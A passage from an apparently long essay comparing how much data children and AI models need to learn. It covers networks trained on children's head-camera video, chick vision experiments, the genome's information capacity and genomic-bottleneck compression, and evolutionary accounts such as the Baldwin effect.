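Deafblind people would make the argument stronger, since they lack both of the senses that Byrnes ranks highest. In *Analytic Study of the Tadoma Method*, Carol Chomsky (1986) tested three deafblind adults who followed speech by resting a hand on the speaker's face. Two had been deafblind since infancy and had learned English this way. Their English compared well with that of hearing people in many respects.

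But the best-known deafblind people had some sight and hearing first. The writer Helen Keller, who earned a university degree, lost both at 19 months. At LeCun's 11 waking hours a day, she had been awake for about 6,400 hours by then, and at the corrected rate her eyes had sent her brain 2.7 × 10^14 bits, more than the information in 40 trillion tokens of text. Many people deafblind from birth acquire little language, but the conditions that cause deafblindness often damage the brain too, so missing data alone can't explain their difficulties. There are also few clear cases of people deafblind from birth who learned language well, so people born blind are better evidence.

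### Touch and language as substitutes

A defender of sensory data can reply that touch and language carry much of the same structure as sight. A blind child can learn by touch that objects are solid, stay where they are put and fall when dropped, and can learn much of the rest from what other people say. Zheng and Meister point out that a device can now describe a scene aloud to a blind person at the pace of ordinary speech, while implants that send camera images into the eye have left every recipient legally blind.

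The findings on animals complicate the idea that blind people learn appearances mainly from descriptions. People mention an animal's colour more readily than the details of its shape, so if that idea were right, blind people should know colour best. Kim and her co-authors concluded that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is. A person who knows that a crow is a bird can work out that it has feathers without being told.

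The reply is plausible, but it undercuts LeCun's use of the numbers. If touch, talk and inference can teach nearly everything that matters for general intelligence, most of the visual stream is unnecessary for that purpose, and its size is a poor guide to how much data a person needs. Sighted children may still learn a great deal by looking that blind children learn in other ways.

### Counting what models see

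Byrnes adds that anyone who counts a child's sight should also count models' images and video. V-JEPA 2, a Meta video model that LeCun presents as having some common sense, trained on a million hours of video, about 18 times the roughly 56,000 hours a twelve-year-old has been awake. But V-JEPA 2 can't hold a conversation, so its hours of video can't simply be added to a chatbot's text. Many chatbots do train on images, and Meta describes Llama 4 Scout's 40 trillion tokens as multimodal, so the LessWrong post's figure for text already includes some images.

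A comparison that counts all of a child's sensory data also has to count everything the child learns from it. LeCun's examples of what people learn from the physical world are a ten-year-old who can clear the dinner table without practice and a teenager who learns to drive in 20 hours. The same visual data that helps a child learn the word "ball" also helps the child learn to catch one and to cross a room. Counting all of that data as language training, and then comparing the child with a model that only has to produce text, makes the child seem a less efficient learner than it is.

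## What can a network learn from a child's own video?

Researchers can test what a child's visual experience can teach by putting a small camera on the child's head and training a network, starting from random weights, on the recordings alone. If the network acquires an ability, the recordings contained enough data for at least a network of that design to learn it. If it fails, the cause may be the network or the recordings, which capture only a small part of what the child saw.

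### The recordings

*SAYCam* (Sullivan, Mei and colleagues, 2021) describes recordings of three children who wore a camera for about two hours a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months. *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (Orhan, Gupta and Lake, 2020) gives the totals as 221 hours from a child known as S, 141 from A and 137 from Y. If S was awake for ten hours a day, that period included about 7,900 waking hours, and the camera recorded less than 3% of them.

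A newer collection, BabyView, has sharper video and more children. The 2025 release contains 868 hours of video, most of it from 34 children between five months and three years old. In total, that is about three months of one child's waking life.

A head camera doesn't record touch, effort or exactly where the eyes are pointing. But the network benefits because the child turned towards whatever was interesting and adults held things up for the child to see. Most of the networks also go through the same recordings many times.

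### Objects and actions

Most networks in these studies are self-supervised, meaning they learn without labels. Some learn to fill in hidden parts of the video, and others learn to give similar outputs for different views of the same scene. To test what a network has learned, researchers usually freeze its weights and train a linear readout, a single small layer on top, with labelled pictures. The readout can only combine what the network already computes, so it scores well only if the network has made the categories easy to separate.

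*Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?* (Shi, Cai and Stefanov, 2025) compared several networks trained on 194 hours of S's video. One of the best networks sorted frames from S's recordings into 26 categories with 73% accuracy, and toys from a separate collection into 12 categories with 81%. Random guessing would score about 4% and 8%. A network that learned from the same video by filling in hidden patches scored only 59% and 33%, so accuracy depends a good deal on the training method.

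More video also helps. Orhan and others had earlier trained a model on about 200 hours of S's recordings and fitted a trend line to predict how well it would recognise actions if trained on more video. *HVM-1* (Orhan, 2024) then combined SAYCam with other first-person video, mostly of adults, to reach nearly 5,000 hours, or a little over a year of waking life. Given 10 or 50 labelled clips of each action, the new models clearly beat the trend line. Orhan suggests that the greater variety of people and places may explain the gain. If so, 5,000 hours from one child might have helped less.

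The models also performed almost as well as one trained on 1,330 hours of varied YouTube clips. But they did slightly worse on ten simple actions that a two-and-a-half-year-old should understand, such as opening something or picking something up, than on the other actions, many of which were more specific. With 50 labelled clips per action, the model's top five guesses included the right answer 65% of the time for the simple actions and 71% for the others.

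### A model that predicts the next moment

Children don't get thousands of labelled frames, so a readout trained on labels is a poor model of how they learn to see. Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, built a network that can do several visual tasks without such a readout. "Zero-shot" means that the network gets no examples of the task, and a world model is a learned model of how an environment changes.

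The network learns from pairs of video frames between 150 and 450 milliseconds apart, each divided into 1,024 square patches. It receives the whole first frame and a random 10% of the patches in the second, and has to predict the rest:

predicted second frame = Ψ(first frame, 10% of second frame)

Here Ψ is the network, and training adjusts its weights to reduce the average squared difference between the predicted and real pixels. The first frame shows what everything looks like, and the few patches from the second show how the camera and the objects have moved. To fill in the remaining 90% of the second frame, the network has to learn which parts of a scene move together. After training, revealing ten of the 1,024 patches cut the prediction error by 65%, and revealing 10% of them cut it by 90%.

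Aw and colleagues then extract information from the trained network by making a small change to its input and comparing the predictions. To follow a point from one frame to the next, they paint a white dot on it in the first frame and run the network with and without the dot. The place where the two predictions differ most is the point's predicted position in the next frame. The same procedure on a left-eye and a right-eye image gives relative depth, because near points shift more between the two images than far ones.

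To outline an object, the researchers move one patch of it in the second frame and have the network fill in the rest. They hold the corners of the picture still so the network doesn't treat the change as camera movement. Whatever moves along with the patch counts as part of the object. To test simple physics, they give the network the hand's final position and have it predict the scene, for instance when the hand pushes one object into another.

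The ranges in the table cover two network sizes (170 million and 1 billion weights) and, for physics, two ways of measuring how close a prediction is. Each supervised system learned from labelled data for its own task.

| Task | Trained on BabyView | Trained on 7,000 hours of varied video | Supervised systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a point (accuracy averaged over five tolerances) | 62–65% | 71–74% | Up to 63% from two frames; 75% from the whole video |
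| Judging which of two points is farther | 89–94% | 96–98% | 88–89% from one image; 100% from two |
| Outlining objects (overlap with the true outline, from 0 to 1) | 0.50 | 0.52–0.61 | 0.51 for the best Mask2Former; 0.62 for SAM 2 |
| Simple physics | 94–99% | 98–100% | None available |

The BabyView networks therefore match many specialised systems on these tasks, though the strongest specialised systems are still better. The depth result calls for some caution because the network had two images to work from, whereas the supervised systems it matched or beat had one, as did the people who scored 84.5% on the same kind of question. The test also had only 103 pairs of points.

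The physics test is easier than its scores suggest. A prediction passes if it is closer to what happened than to the scene before the hand moved, so predicting only part of the object's movement can be enough. On a finer measure, where 1 is a perfect prediction of the motion and 0 is a prediction of no change, the larger BabyView network averaged 0.85. It did worst when one object was resting on another.

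The network needed surprisingly little variety in its training video. Aw and colleagues trained one version on 132 hours from a single child, recorded between the ages of 9 and 30 months, and it did about as well on most tasks as the version trained on all 34 children. It did similarly well after a single pass through the recordings in chronological order, with clips shuffled only within windows of five minutes to a day. Networks trained on data in order often lose what they learned earlier. The single-pass result is more relevant to children, who also get their experience once and in order.

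### How much the design contributed

Other methods had learned much less from the same recordings. After training on BabyView, DINOv3, a leading self-supervised image model, tracked points with 35% accuracy, compared with 62% for the smaller zero-shot world model. V-JEPA 2, Meta's video model, scored 96% on the physics test in its usual form but 37% after training on BabyView.

DINOv3 has no built-in way to follow a point, so the researchers matched image patches by the similarity of its internal outputs for them. Their own network scored 53% with the same method. So 18 points of the 27-point gap between the networks came from what the new network had learned, and the other 9 came from how the points were tracked. But DINOv3 outlined objects better than the new network when both used patch matching, and the new network was only slightly ahead at the same image resolution when it used its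 own procedure.

The training task mattered too. When the researchers hid 90% of both frames instead of only the second, accuracy on depth fell from 94% to 72%. A designer who chooses the right prediction task can therefore greatly reduce the data a network needs, much as knowing about families reduced what the mushroom forager needed.

The procedures for reading out answers are also knowledge that the network didn't get from the video. Aw and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that in a child these procedures may correspond to "evolutionarily-specified, hard-wired neural circuits". They argue that such short programs would fit within the genome's limited capacity, although a child might instead learn them or work them out when needed. On this view, evolution supplies the architecture, the learning rule and the readouts, while experience supplies everything the network knows about particular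 scenes. Counting only lifetime experience gives 132 hours for the single-child network, but a count that included evolution would have to add the readouts and the choice of training task.

The model leaves out much of what a young child can do. It does not represent the meaning of a scene, such as that one object is a cup and another a dog. The tests also don't cover object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when out of sight, because this requires memory across more than two frames. When several outcomes are possible, the network predicts a blurry average of them. Aw and colleagues also had no matching tests of children, so they assumed that people would score near the maximum and used the supervised systems as a stand-in for human performance.

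### Chicks raised with one object

Newborn chicks allow a better-matched comparison between an animal and a network. They can walk on their first day and need no parental care, so researchers can control everything the chicks see from hatching onwards (Lee, Pak and Wood, 2021, *Modeling Object Recognition in Newborn Chicks using Deep Neural Networks*).

*Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (Pandey, Wood and Wood, 2023) builds on an earlier experiment by Justin Wood with newborn chicks. The chicks hatched in darkness and spent their first week in a chamber where the only object they saw was a virtual one, rotating through 60 degrees on a screen. Chicks become attached to the first object they see and stay near it. In the second week, one screen showed the familiar object from a new angle while another showed an unfamiliar object, and a chick passed a trial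 if it spent more time near the familiar one. The chicks did well on all 11 new ranges of viewing angles.

To train the networks, the researchers rebuilt the chamber in a video-game engine and moved a virtual camera through it, collecting 80,000 images for each version of the experiment. They used vision transformers, a common type of image network that assumes little about how space is organised. The networks learned without labels to give similar outputs for images that appeared within 300 milliseconds of each other. With a linear readout added, they recognised the object from new angles at least as well as the chicks did.

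The chicks saw only one object, which is why Lee, Pak and Wood called their ability "one-shot" learning, but they would have seen a great many images of it. Pandey and colleagues estimate that a visual system learns from about ten images a second. At that rate, a chick that sleeps half the time would see 430,000 images in its first day and about three million in its first week. The networks' 80,000 images are equivalent to a little over two hours of waking experience, but the networks went through them 100 times, for a total of eight million presentations. On these figures, the networks needed much less experience than the chick had, but somewhat more processing.

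The chicks and the networks were matched more closely in the images they saw than in how they were tested. The researchers trained the readout with labelled pictures of both objects, while the chicks had never seen the second object before testing began. A version without any labels also beat chance, which partly answers this objection. The chicks' scores may also understate what they recognised, since a chick can recognise an object and still wander away from it.

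Even so, a network with random initial weights learned to recognise an object from new angles using no more visual variety than the chick had, although only the chick's brain was shaped by evolution. A built-in prior still helped, as convolutional networks, whose design assumes that neighbouring pixels are related, did 7% better than the vision transformers that learned in the same way.

Chicks raised with a single object can also separate it from its background and remember it when it disappears from view. Pandey and colleagues tested only recognition from new angles, so their result doesn't show whether a network could learn object permanence from so little experience.

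### Words

In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues used 61 hours of S's video to train a network to match words with things. *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning* (Vong and Lake, 2026) describes how it works. One part of the network turns a video frame into a list of numbers, and another does the same for the words spoken at that moment. Training makes the two lists more alike when the frame and the words come from the same moment, and less alike when they don't. After many examples, the list for "ball" comes to resemble the lists for frames with balls in them.

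In the test, the network had to pick which of four frames matched a given word. It scored 61.6% across 22 common categories, where random guessing would score 25%. CLIP, a model trained on captioned images from the web, scored only 66.7% on the same test, partly because frames labelled "floor" or "hand" tend to show other things too.

These results might have reflected something unusual about S's recordings. In a study first circulated in 2025, Vong and Lake used speech-recognition software to transcribe all of SAYCam and trained separate networks for the three children. On a new test with 41 categories, the best networks scored 51% for S, 49% for Y and 43% for A. A's parents often talked to each other about things that weren't in view, which gave the network less to learn from. More data from the same child helped only a little. On the original test, training on all of S's recordings gave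 a score of 63%, compared with 57% for the smaller set with the same kind of automatic transcripts.

The networks had trouble outside familiar surroundings. They did worse on frames from another child's home. On photographs of objects against white backgrounds, S's networks scored 36–37%, A's 30% and Y's 28%. These last scores are close to guessing.

In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) set a harder test. They trained two types of network, CLIP+ and LLaVA, on BabyView and tested them on nouns, adjectives and eight kinds of grammatical construction, using both common and rare words from the training speech. Guessing would score 50%. CLIP+ scored 54% and LLaVA 50%. When trained on a similar number of images with written captions, CLIP+ scored 66% and LLaVA 62%. Models trained on web-scale data scored between 79% and 93%.

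Lin and colleagues attribute the failure to how rarely the speech around a child describes what the child is looking at. They measured how much CLIP's ratings differ between real and shuffled pairs of pictures and words, on a scale from 0 to 1. The captioned images scored 0.92, instructional videos 0.19 and BabyView 0.01. Shuffling the captions also lowered performance, but surprisingly slowly. CLIP+ still scored 61% with three quarters of the captions attached to the wrong images. So a network can learn despite many mismatches if the remaining captions are good. BabyView may have too few clear matches for this, and its short sentences and unposed pictures may also lower performance.

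Adding speech didn't improve the networks' vision either. Networks trained on pictures and words together generally recognised objects less well than those trained on pictures alone.

Children have sources of help that these networks barely use. They can follow a pointing finger or an adult's gaze, connect a word with something that happened a moment ago, and pick up the thing someone is naming. Lin and colleagues list all of these among the advances they think a solution will need. Some of this information is already in the recordings, and better methods could use it, but a camera can't record how a ball feels to the child holding it.

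With current methods, a few hundred hours of children's own video are enough for a network to learn to follow motion, judge relative depth, outline objects and predict simple contact between them, if its designers supply the training task and the readouts. Training on the same kind of data can also make common objects easy for a network to tell apart, but the network needs labels to name them. Current networks fall well short of what children eventually learn about words and grammar.

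That last comparison is unfair in one respect, because the networks had less experience to learn from than babies do. Babies usually start to learn their first words between six and nine months, according to Shi and colleagues. At ten waking hours a day, a six-month-old has been awake for about 1,800 hours, twice the length of BabyView. None of these studies had thousands of hours of video from one child, so they can't show whether a network with a toddler's full experience would still have trouble with words.

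## How much knowledge could evolution have stored in the genome?

Aw and colleagues suggest that evolution wired a child's visual readouts into the brain, which is possible only if the genome has room for them. DNA is a chain of chemical units called base pairs, which come in four kinds, so each can hold at most two bits. *The complete sequence of a human genome*, published in 2022, counts 3,054,815,472 base pairs, so the genome can hold at most 764 megabytes. A person has two copies of the genome, one from each parent, but they are nearly identical, so the second adds little. Patel's figure of 3 gigabytes is about four times too large because it allows a whole byte for each base pair, when two bits are enough.

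Much of this DNA probably does little to build a body. Biologists look for the parts that matter by comparing species. Selection tends to remove harmful mutations, so the sequences where they occur change more slowly than they would by chance. *Leveraging Base Pair Mammalian Constraint to Understand Genetic Variation and Human Disease*, which compares 240 mammals, estimates that about 13% of the human genome is under some constraint and 3.5% is under the strongest constraint. Those shares could hold about 100 and 25 megabytes. The estimate depends on the threshold and the species compared. *Identification of constrained sequence elements across 239 primate genomes* gives 7.1% across mammals and 3.1% across primates.

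Neither figure is a strict limit. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) point out in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* that constrained DNA probably holds less than two bits per base pair, because several sequences can do the same job. But DNA with no detectable constraint could hold a good deal of information in total, spread thinly over many positions. The genome's information is also used to build the whole body, and the brain's share is hard to state because many genes that are active in the brain also work in other organs.

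### Why the genome can't list every connection

Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, compares the genome's capacity with the size of a complete wiring list. A human brain has about 10^11 neurons with more than 1,000 synapses each, or some 10^14 synapses. Picking out one target neuron from 10^11 takes log2(10^11), or about 37 bits:

10^14 synapses × 37 bits = 3.7 × 10^15 bits ≈ 460 terabytes

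This figure is about 600,000 times the capacity of the whole genome and nearly five million times that of its constrained part, and it doesn't include the strength of each connection. Limiting each neuron to its 10,000 nearest neighbours would reduce the information needed per connection to 13 bits, but the total would still be far more than the genome can hold.

Small animals don't face this limit. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a table of every possible connection has about 90,000 entries. Its genome can hold about 200 million bits. The worm's wiring is largely the same from one individual to the next.

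A mammal's genome must instead contain rules for growing the connections, and a rule can be far shorter than the wiring it produces. "Connect to your four nearest neighbours" specifies a grid of any size. Other rules connect nerve fibres to cells that carry a particular chemical marker, or repeat the same small circuit thousands of times across the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. Zador gives another example of a simple rule: find the network that plays Go as well as possible, given the rules of the game. This rule is very short, but it produces an excellent player only after a vast amount of practice.

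Short rules can't produce every possible brain, though. A genome of 6.1 billion bits can distinguish at most 2^(6.1 billion) wiring diagrams, a tiny fraction of those that a full list of connections could describe, and the ones it can specify are very regular. Storing knowledge in the genome is also useful only if the knowledge stays true for many generations. In Zador's example, a fruit-eating animal might be born with a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local fruit grows. Children likewise have to learn the vocabulary of English.

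### Compressing a network into a small genome

Zador calls the mismatch between genome and brain the "genomic bottleneck", and suspects that it helps, because a genome with little room would favour general wiring rules over details that suit only one situation. He notes that our genome could have been larger, since the marbled lungfish's is more than 40 times the size. But much of the lungfish's extra DNA is repetitive, so a larger genome would not necessarily have had more room for wiring rules.

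Zador and three co-workers later tested the idea on artificial networks in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024). They used a large network to perform a task and a much smaller one to stand in for the genome. In the simplest version, each neuron in the large network has a label of ten binary digits, like a set of molecular tags that are either present or absent. The small network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every pair of connected neurons generates all the large network's weights.

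The aim is to find a genome G that makes this quantity as small as possible:

J = E₀(G) + γH(G)

E₀ is the large network's error before any training of its own, H is the size of the genome, and γ sets how much weight a smaller genome gets. In practice, the researchers fixed the genome's size and minimised the error. They trained the large network briefly on the task, then trained the small network to reproduce the resulting weights. The copy was only rough, and the large network began its next round from it. For handwritten digits, they repeated this 500 times.

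| Task | Compression | Performance with no further training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading handwritten digits | 322 times | 94% correct (98% after ordinary training) |
| Reading handwritten digits | 1,038 times | 79% correct |
| Sorting photographs into ten categories | 92 times | 76% correct (89% after ordinary training) |
| Playing the video game BeamRider | 492 times | Almost the full trained score, with little loss up to about 3,500 times |
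| Running as a simulated cheetah | 4.9 times | Close to the full trained score |

In the most compressed digit reader, 613 numbers generated a network of 636,010 numbers. When the researchers shuffled the generated weights of a digit reader, its accuracy fell to 10%, the score expected from guessing on either image task. The small network that generated the weights was therefore supplying a useful arrangement of them, not only a sensible range of values.

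The brain would need compression of around 600,000 times, far more than in any of these results. Larger networks may allow more compression, because the labels grow slowly with the number of neurons. Ten binary tags distinguish 1,024 neurons, and 37 are enough for all 10^11 in a brain. But a small genome may not be able to do anything useful with short labels, and the networks for the running task could be compressed much less than those for the games.

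*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) applies a similar method to recurrent networks, whose activity feeds back into itself. On two memory tasks, the generated networks performed as well as directly trained ones and had much simpler weights.

Encoding a skill in the genome is harder for real evolution than for these algorithms. Shuvaev and colleagues passed the weights that a network had learned back into its genome, which they acknowledge is biologically unrealistic. An animal can't write what it has learned into its DNA. Their results therefore show that a small genome can encode a skill, but not whether mutation and selection could find such a genome. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025) describes a 2022 study by Stöckl, Lang and Maass that comes closer to real evolution. They used an evolutionary search to adjust only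 the probabilities of connections between types of cell, and the resulting networks could control movement without training.

### A better start without faster learning

The Transmitter's *What the brain can teach artificial neural networks* presents the genomic bottleneck as the reason animals need so much less data than AI. The experiments only partly support this. On the photographs, the compressed networks started at a higher score but improved along the same curve as networks that began with random weights. Such a learner would need fewer examples to reach a given score, but only because it skipped the early part of the curve.

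Results on new tasks were mixed. A genome evolved for handwritten digits made a network slightly slower at learning to recognise clothing. A genome evolved for photographs cut the training needed to read house numbers from about 20 passes through the data to one. Copying all the trained weights did equally well, but the genome was 92 times smaller. When the researchers transferred only the first layer, which picks out simple visual features, the compressed version reached 50% accuracy in 3.2 passes, compared with 4.8 for a direct copy. Transferring only the last two layers slowed learning.

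The best evidence that compression favours general solutions comes from a simulated cheetah. With ordinary training, the cheetah often learned to move in odd ways, such as sliding along on its back, while the compressed networks learned only normal running. When the researchers increased gravity by half, the compressed networks adapted much faster than direct copies of the ordinary ones, which first had to unlearn the odd movements.

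### How much information selection can write

Zador describes the brain's wiring rules as the product of selection on quadrillions of individuals over hundreds of millions of years. If each of a quadrillion lives had contributed one bit, the total would be over 100,000 times what the human genome can hold. Almost nothing those animals saw or did is recorded in our DNA. An animal's experience affects the DNA of later generations mainly through how many offspring the animal leaves, and that number carries very little information per life.

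Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gives a simple version of the limit in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*. If every couple has 16 children and only two of them reproduce, selection keeps one in eight children, or log2(8) = 3 bits. Yudkowsky estimates that mammals typically get around one bit per generation, shared among all the genes under selection.

The geneticist Motoo Kimura had arrived at less. Kimura (1960), in *Genetic load of a population and its significance in evolution*, derived the rate from the fitness that a population gives up while a better gene variant replaces an older one:

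H = L / ln 2 ≈ 1.44 × L bits per generation

He estimated this cost, L, at 0.199, which gives a gain of 0.29 bits per generation. He calculated that the ancestors of today's higher animals had accumulated around 10^8 bits, or 12.5 megabytes, over the past 500 million years.

Selection also has to protect old information from new mutations. *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)* sets out Yudkowsky's argument that if selection supplies one bit per generation and mutation introduces one error per 100 million bases, mammals can maintain at most 100 million meaningful bases, or 25 megabytes. The comparison of 240 mammals suggests this limit is too low, since 13% of the human genome is about 400 million bases. Yudkowsky later added that simulations had failed to match the argument.

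Sexual reproduction can raise the limit. In a 2003 textbook, the physicist David MacKay modelled a population whose fitness depends on G separate positions in the genome. The population gains about one bit per generation with mutation alone, but with sex it can gain on the order of √G bits, or 10,000 if G is 100 million. Shuffling the parents' genes gives some children many more good variants than others, so selection can improve many positions at once. But the model adds up the effects of all the positions, whereas real genes interact, and a variant that helps in one combination may do harm in another.

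Hledík and colleagues proved a more general bound:

information gained per generation ≤ k × N × C

They measure information by how far selection moves a population away from what mutation and chance alone would produce, so forcing one position to hold a particular base adds two bits. N is the size of the population, k is 1 for asexual and 2 for sexual reproduction, and C is a measure of how much individuals differ in fitness. The factor N puts this bound far above the early ones, but selection can get close to it only by acting weakly on each position. For the same total difference in fitness, slightly shifting the odds for thousands of variants gains much more information than driving a single variant through the whole population in one generation.

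For a population of 10,000 and a C of 0.03, the bound is 600 bits per generation. At that rate, a million generations could add up to 75 megabytes, about a tenth of the genome's capacity. Hledík and colleagues consider this possible in theory but "unlikely to have happened", because some selection was probably strong and changing conditions would have reversed some of the gains.

These rates give a wide range for how much genetic information could be uniquely human. If our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees about 250,000 generations ago, Kimura's rate allows nine kilobytes of new information since then, and 600 bits per generation allows 19 megabytes. Either amount has to cover changes to the whole body. Nine kilobytes is too little to store a library of concepts, but it could be enough to make an existing kind of brain grow larger.

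A small amount of stored information can still greatly reduce the data a learner needs. The mushroom forager's three families contained only 17 bits of information, but with them she needed 118 fewer examples.

### Innate concepts

According to the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, evolution gave infants a few systems of "core knowledge", which represent objects, agents, number and the layout of places. Older children build their other concepts on these systems. Such a system would be a strong prior, because a child who already expects the world to contain solid, lasting objects has far fewer explanations of a scene to consider.

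Some animals inherit detailed behaviour. Zador cites related species of deer mice that dig burrows of different lengths and shapes. Pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. *Complex computation from developmental priors* mentions that mice react defensively to a looming shape and that newly hatched turtles head for the sea.

In people and other primates, the evidence that comes closest to showing inherited concepts is about faces. Infants can tell faces apart soon after birth, and monkeys raised without seeing faces prefer them at first sight. A crude detector for the layout of eyes and mouth could produce this preference, and experience could supply the rest. Zador holds that the brain inherits a scaffold for processing faces and learns the particular faces.

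There is also evidence that newborns are sensitive to number. In 2009, Izard, Spelke and others played newborns sequences of 4 or 12 syllables, and the newborns looked longer at pictures with the matching number of objects. The evidence that newborns see a partly hidden object as a single thing is less clear. When a rod moves behind a box that hides its middle, four-month-olds seem to see one rod, but newborns in a 1990 experiment seemed to see two pieces. A later experiment with a different kind of motion found that newborns could see one rod. The ability might therefore develop through experience, or it might be present at birth but limited by newborns' poor eyesight.

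### A cortex that learns from scratch

Steven Byrnes, who doubted that sensory data explains human intelligence, thinks evolution supplied very little knowledge in Spelke's sense. On his view, the cortex, the cerebellum and the striatum (a region involved in learning from reward) start life as learning algorithms that have not yet learned anything. The much smaller brainstem and hypothalamus hold innate reflexes and drives, which Byrnes would not call knowledge. The brainstem can trigger vomiting in someone who has never heard of it, much as a thermostat turns on a heater.

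On this view, the genome still specifies the cortex's architecture, its learning rules and the initial connections between its areas. These can greatly reduce the data a learner needs without encoding anything about particular objects. The convolutional networks in the chick experiment had this kind of prior before training, even though their weights were random.

The uniformity of the cortex fits this account. Zador notes that the areas for sight and hearing are wired in much the same way, which suggests that one general circuit serves many purposes. Mriganka Sur's group redirected signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the auditory cortex, which normally handles sound. This area then developed a rough version of the visual cortex's map of edge directions, so at least part of that organisation depends on the input. Place cells, which fire when an animal is in a particular spot, also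 fit this account. They form a map the first time a rat pup explores outside the nest, but what they map depends on where the pup is.

The deer mice are not a clear counterexample, because their instructions for digging a burrow might lie outside the cortex. An innate sense of number would be harder to reconcile with the claim if it turned out to depend on cortical circuits that had never received relevant input.

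Patel argues from the genome's size that evolution can't have provided anything like pretrained weights. He thinks evolution more likely found good hyperparameters (settings such as a network's size and how fast it learns) and good loss functions, which define what counts as an error. The compression experiments weaken the argument from size, since a genome can generate useful weights without listing them. The argument is stronger against the claim that the genome stores many unrelated facts, because such facts have little regularity to compress.

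### Built-in rewards

According to Patel, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone thinks the loss functions were evolution's more important discovery. Two brains with the same learning algorithm would learn very different things if only one found human voices rewarding. A baby that enjoys faces, speech and making things happen will seek out informative experiences, and so may need fewer of them.

Emotions may be part of this system. Sutskever told Patel about a man who had stopped feeling emotion after brain damage. He could still speak well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. Sutskever suggests that emotions shape the brain's value function in a way "hardcoded by evolution". A value function estimates how well things are going before the final result is known. A chess player who loses a piece can learn from the mistake at once, while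 a program that learns only from the final score has to finish the game first. Sutskever thinks a system could learn the same things without a value function, but more slowly, so having one would improve sample efficiency.

Rewards also need little space in the genome. Sutskever describes emotions as mostly inherited from earlier mammals and fairly simple, which makes them useful in many situations. They can also mislead, as hunger does where food is abundant. Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, likewise treat emotions as feedback that drives learning. In their example, a speaker who is corrected in public feels embarrassed and avoids repeating the mistake, whereas a chatbot apologises but can't learn from any such feeling.

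However, the man with brain damage is weak evidence about learning, because he had acquired his language and knowledge before the injury. His case suggests that emotion matters for making decisions, but we can't tell from it how much emotion had helped him learn. The reward account also requires at least a few crude detectors from the theory of innate concepts, since a brain that rewards a smile needs some way to recognise one.

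### Evidence that could separate these accounts

The three accounts can each be right about different parts of the brain, and Byrnes's view combines a blank cortex with innate drives. But they predict different things about what happens before and during an animal's first experiences.

Researchers could raise chicks in virtual worlds that break physical rules, for instance by making every object vanish for good once it passes behind a screen. If the chicks still searched for hidden objects, that would suggest their concept of an object is innate. If they came to expect objects to vanish, the concept would more likely be learned. In people, the best evidence for innate concepts would be newborns passing tests of objects or number that a simple detector can't pass. Recordings from the cortex before it has had relevant input would test Byrnes's view, which predicts that cortical signals carry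 no useful knowledge at that stage.

An animal's first attempts at a behavior can help show what role rewards play in it. A mouse that digs its species' burrow correctly on the first try can't have learned the shape by finding some burrows more satisfying than others. If its early burrows are poor and improve with practice, an inherited preference for long tunnels becomes a plausible explanation.

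Artificial networks allow a more direct comparison. An experimenter could give three versions of a network the same small number of bits of inherited information, using them to specify initial weights in the first, architecture and learning rules in the second, and rewards in the third. The experimenter could then train all three on the same experience and measure how many examples each kind of inheritance saves per bit.

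## Is evolution to a human what pretraining is to a language model?

Evolution's closest counterpart in machine learning may be meta-learning, which has one learning process inside another. The inner loop learns a single task from a little data. The outer loop runs over many tasks and adjusts the state from which the inner loop starts. It looks for

θ* = argmin_θ E_T [ L_T( A(θ, D_T) ) ]

Here θ is the starting state, T is a task drawn from some collection, and D_T is the data the inner learner gets for that task. A is the inner learning procedure, and L_T is the error on new examples of the same task after learning. E_T averages over tasks, and argmin picks the θ with the lowest average error. Ordinary training leaves out A and looks for the θ that performs best without further learning. A newborn would do badly by that standard because it can't speak any language, but it may be an excellent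 starting state by the meta-learning standard, which measures error only after the child has listened for a few years.

### How learning can guide evolution

Learning can influence evolution even though animals don't genetically pass on what they learn. In 1896, the psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed an indirect route, now known as the Baldwin effect. Hinton and Nowlan simulated it in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987).

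Each simulated organism has 20 possible connections in its brain, with one gene for each. A gene can make the connection (1), leave it out (0), or leave the decision to learning (?). Only one of the 2^20 (about a million) possible wirings is useful. During its life, an organism tries random settings for the connections marked ? until it finds the right wiring or runs out of tries.

Fontanari and Santos (2017), in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, give the fitness of an organism that succeeds on guess g, with a limit of 1,000 guesses:

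w = 1 + 19 × (1 − g/1000)

An organism born with the right wiring scores 20, and one that never finds it scores 1. A single wrong gene makes finding it impossible. With ten correct genes and ten open ones, there are 1,024 settings to try, so an organism has a 62% chance of finding the right one. An organism with 15 correct genes and five open ones needs 32 guesses on average and scores about 19.4.

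Without learning, an organism with 19 correct genes does no better than one with none, so selection has no effect until chance produces all 20 at once. Learning helps because each open gene that becomes correct halves the number of settings left to try. Hinton and Nowlan's population found the good wiring after far fewer than a million organisms, whereas evolution without learning never found it. Offspring inherited only their parents' genes, including the open ones, and not the settings their parents had guessed correctly.

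Fontanari and Santos argue that the original simulation showed only that selection favours the ability to learn, because many genes were still open to learning when it ended. They ran the model until every organism was genetically identical. All 20 genes became fixed in the correct form in 17% of runs, compared with an estimated one in ten million without learning. Correctly fixing all 20 was less likely when learning was very easy, because an organism that can quickly guess the last few settings gains little by inheriting them. If real evolution works similarly, it should tend to build in what is hard to learn and leave the rest to experience.

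Hinton and Nowlan acknowledged that their model is an extreme case. If partly correct wiring is already useful, evolution can improve it gradually, with less help from learning. The organism also has to recognise the right wiring when it finds it, so a way to judge success must evolve first.

### Networks that learn with frozen weights

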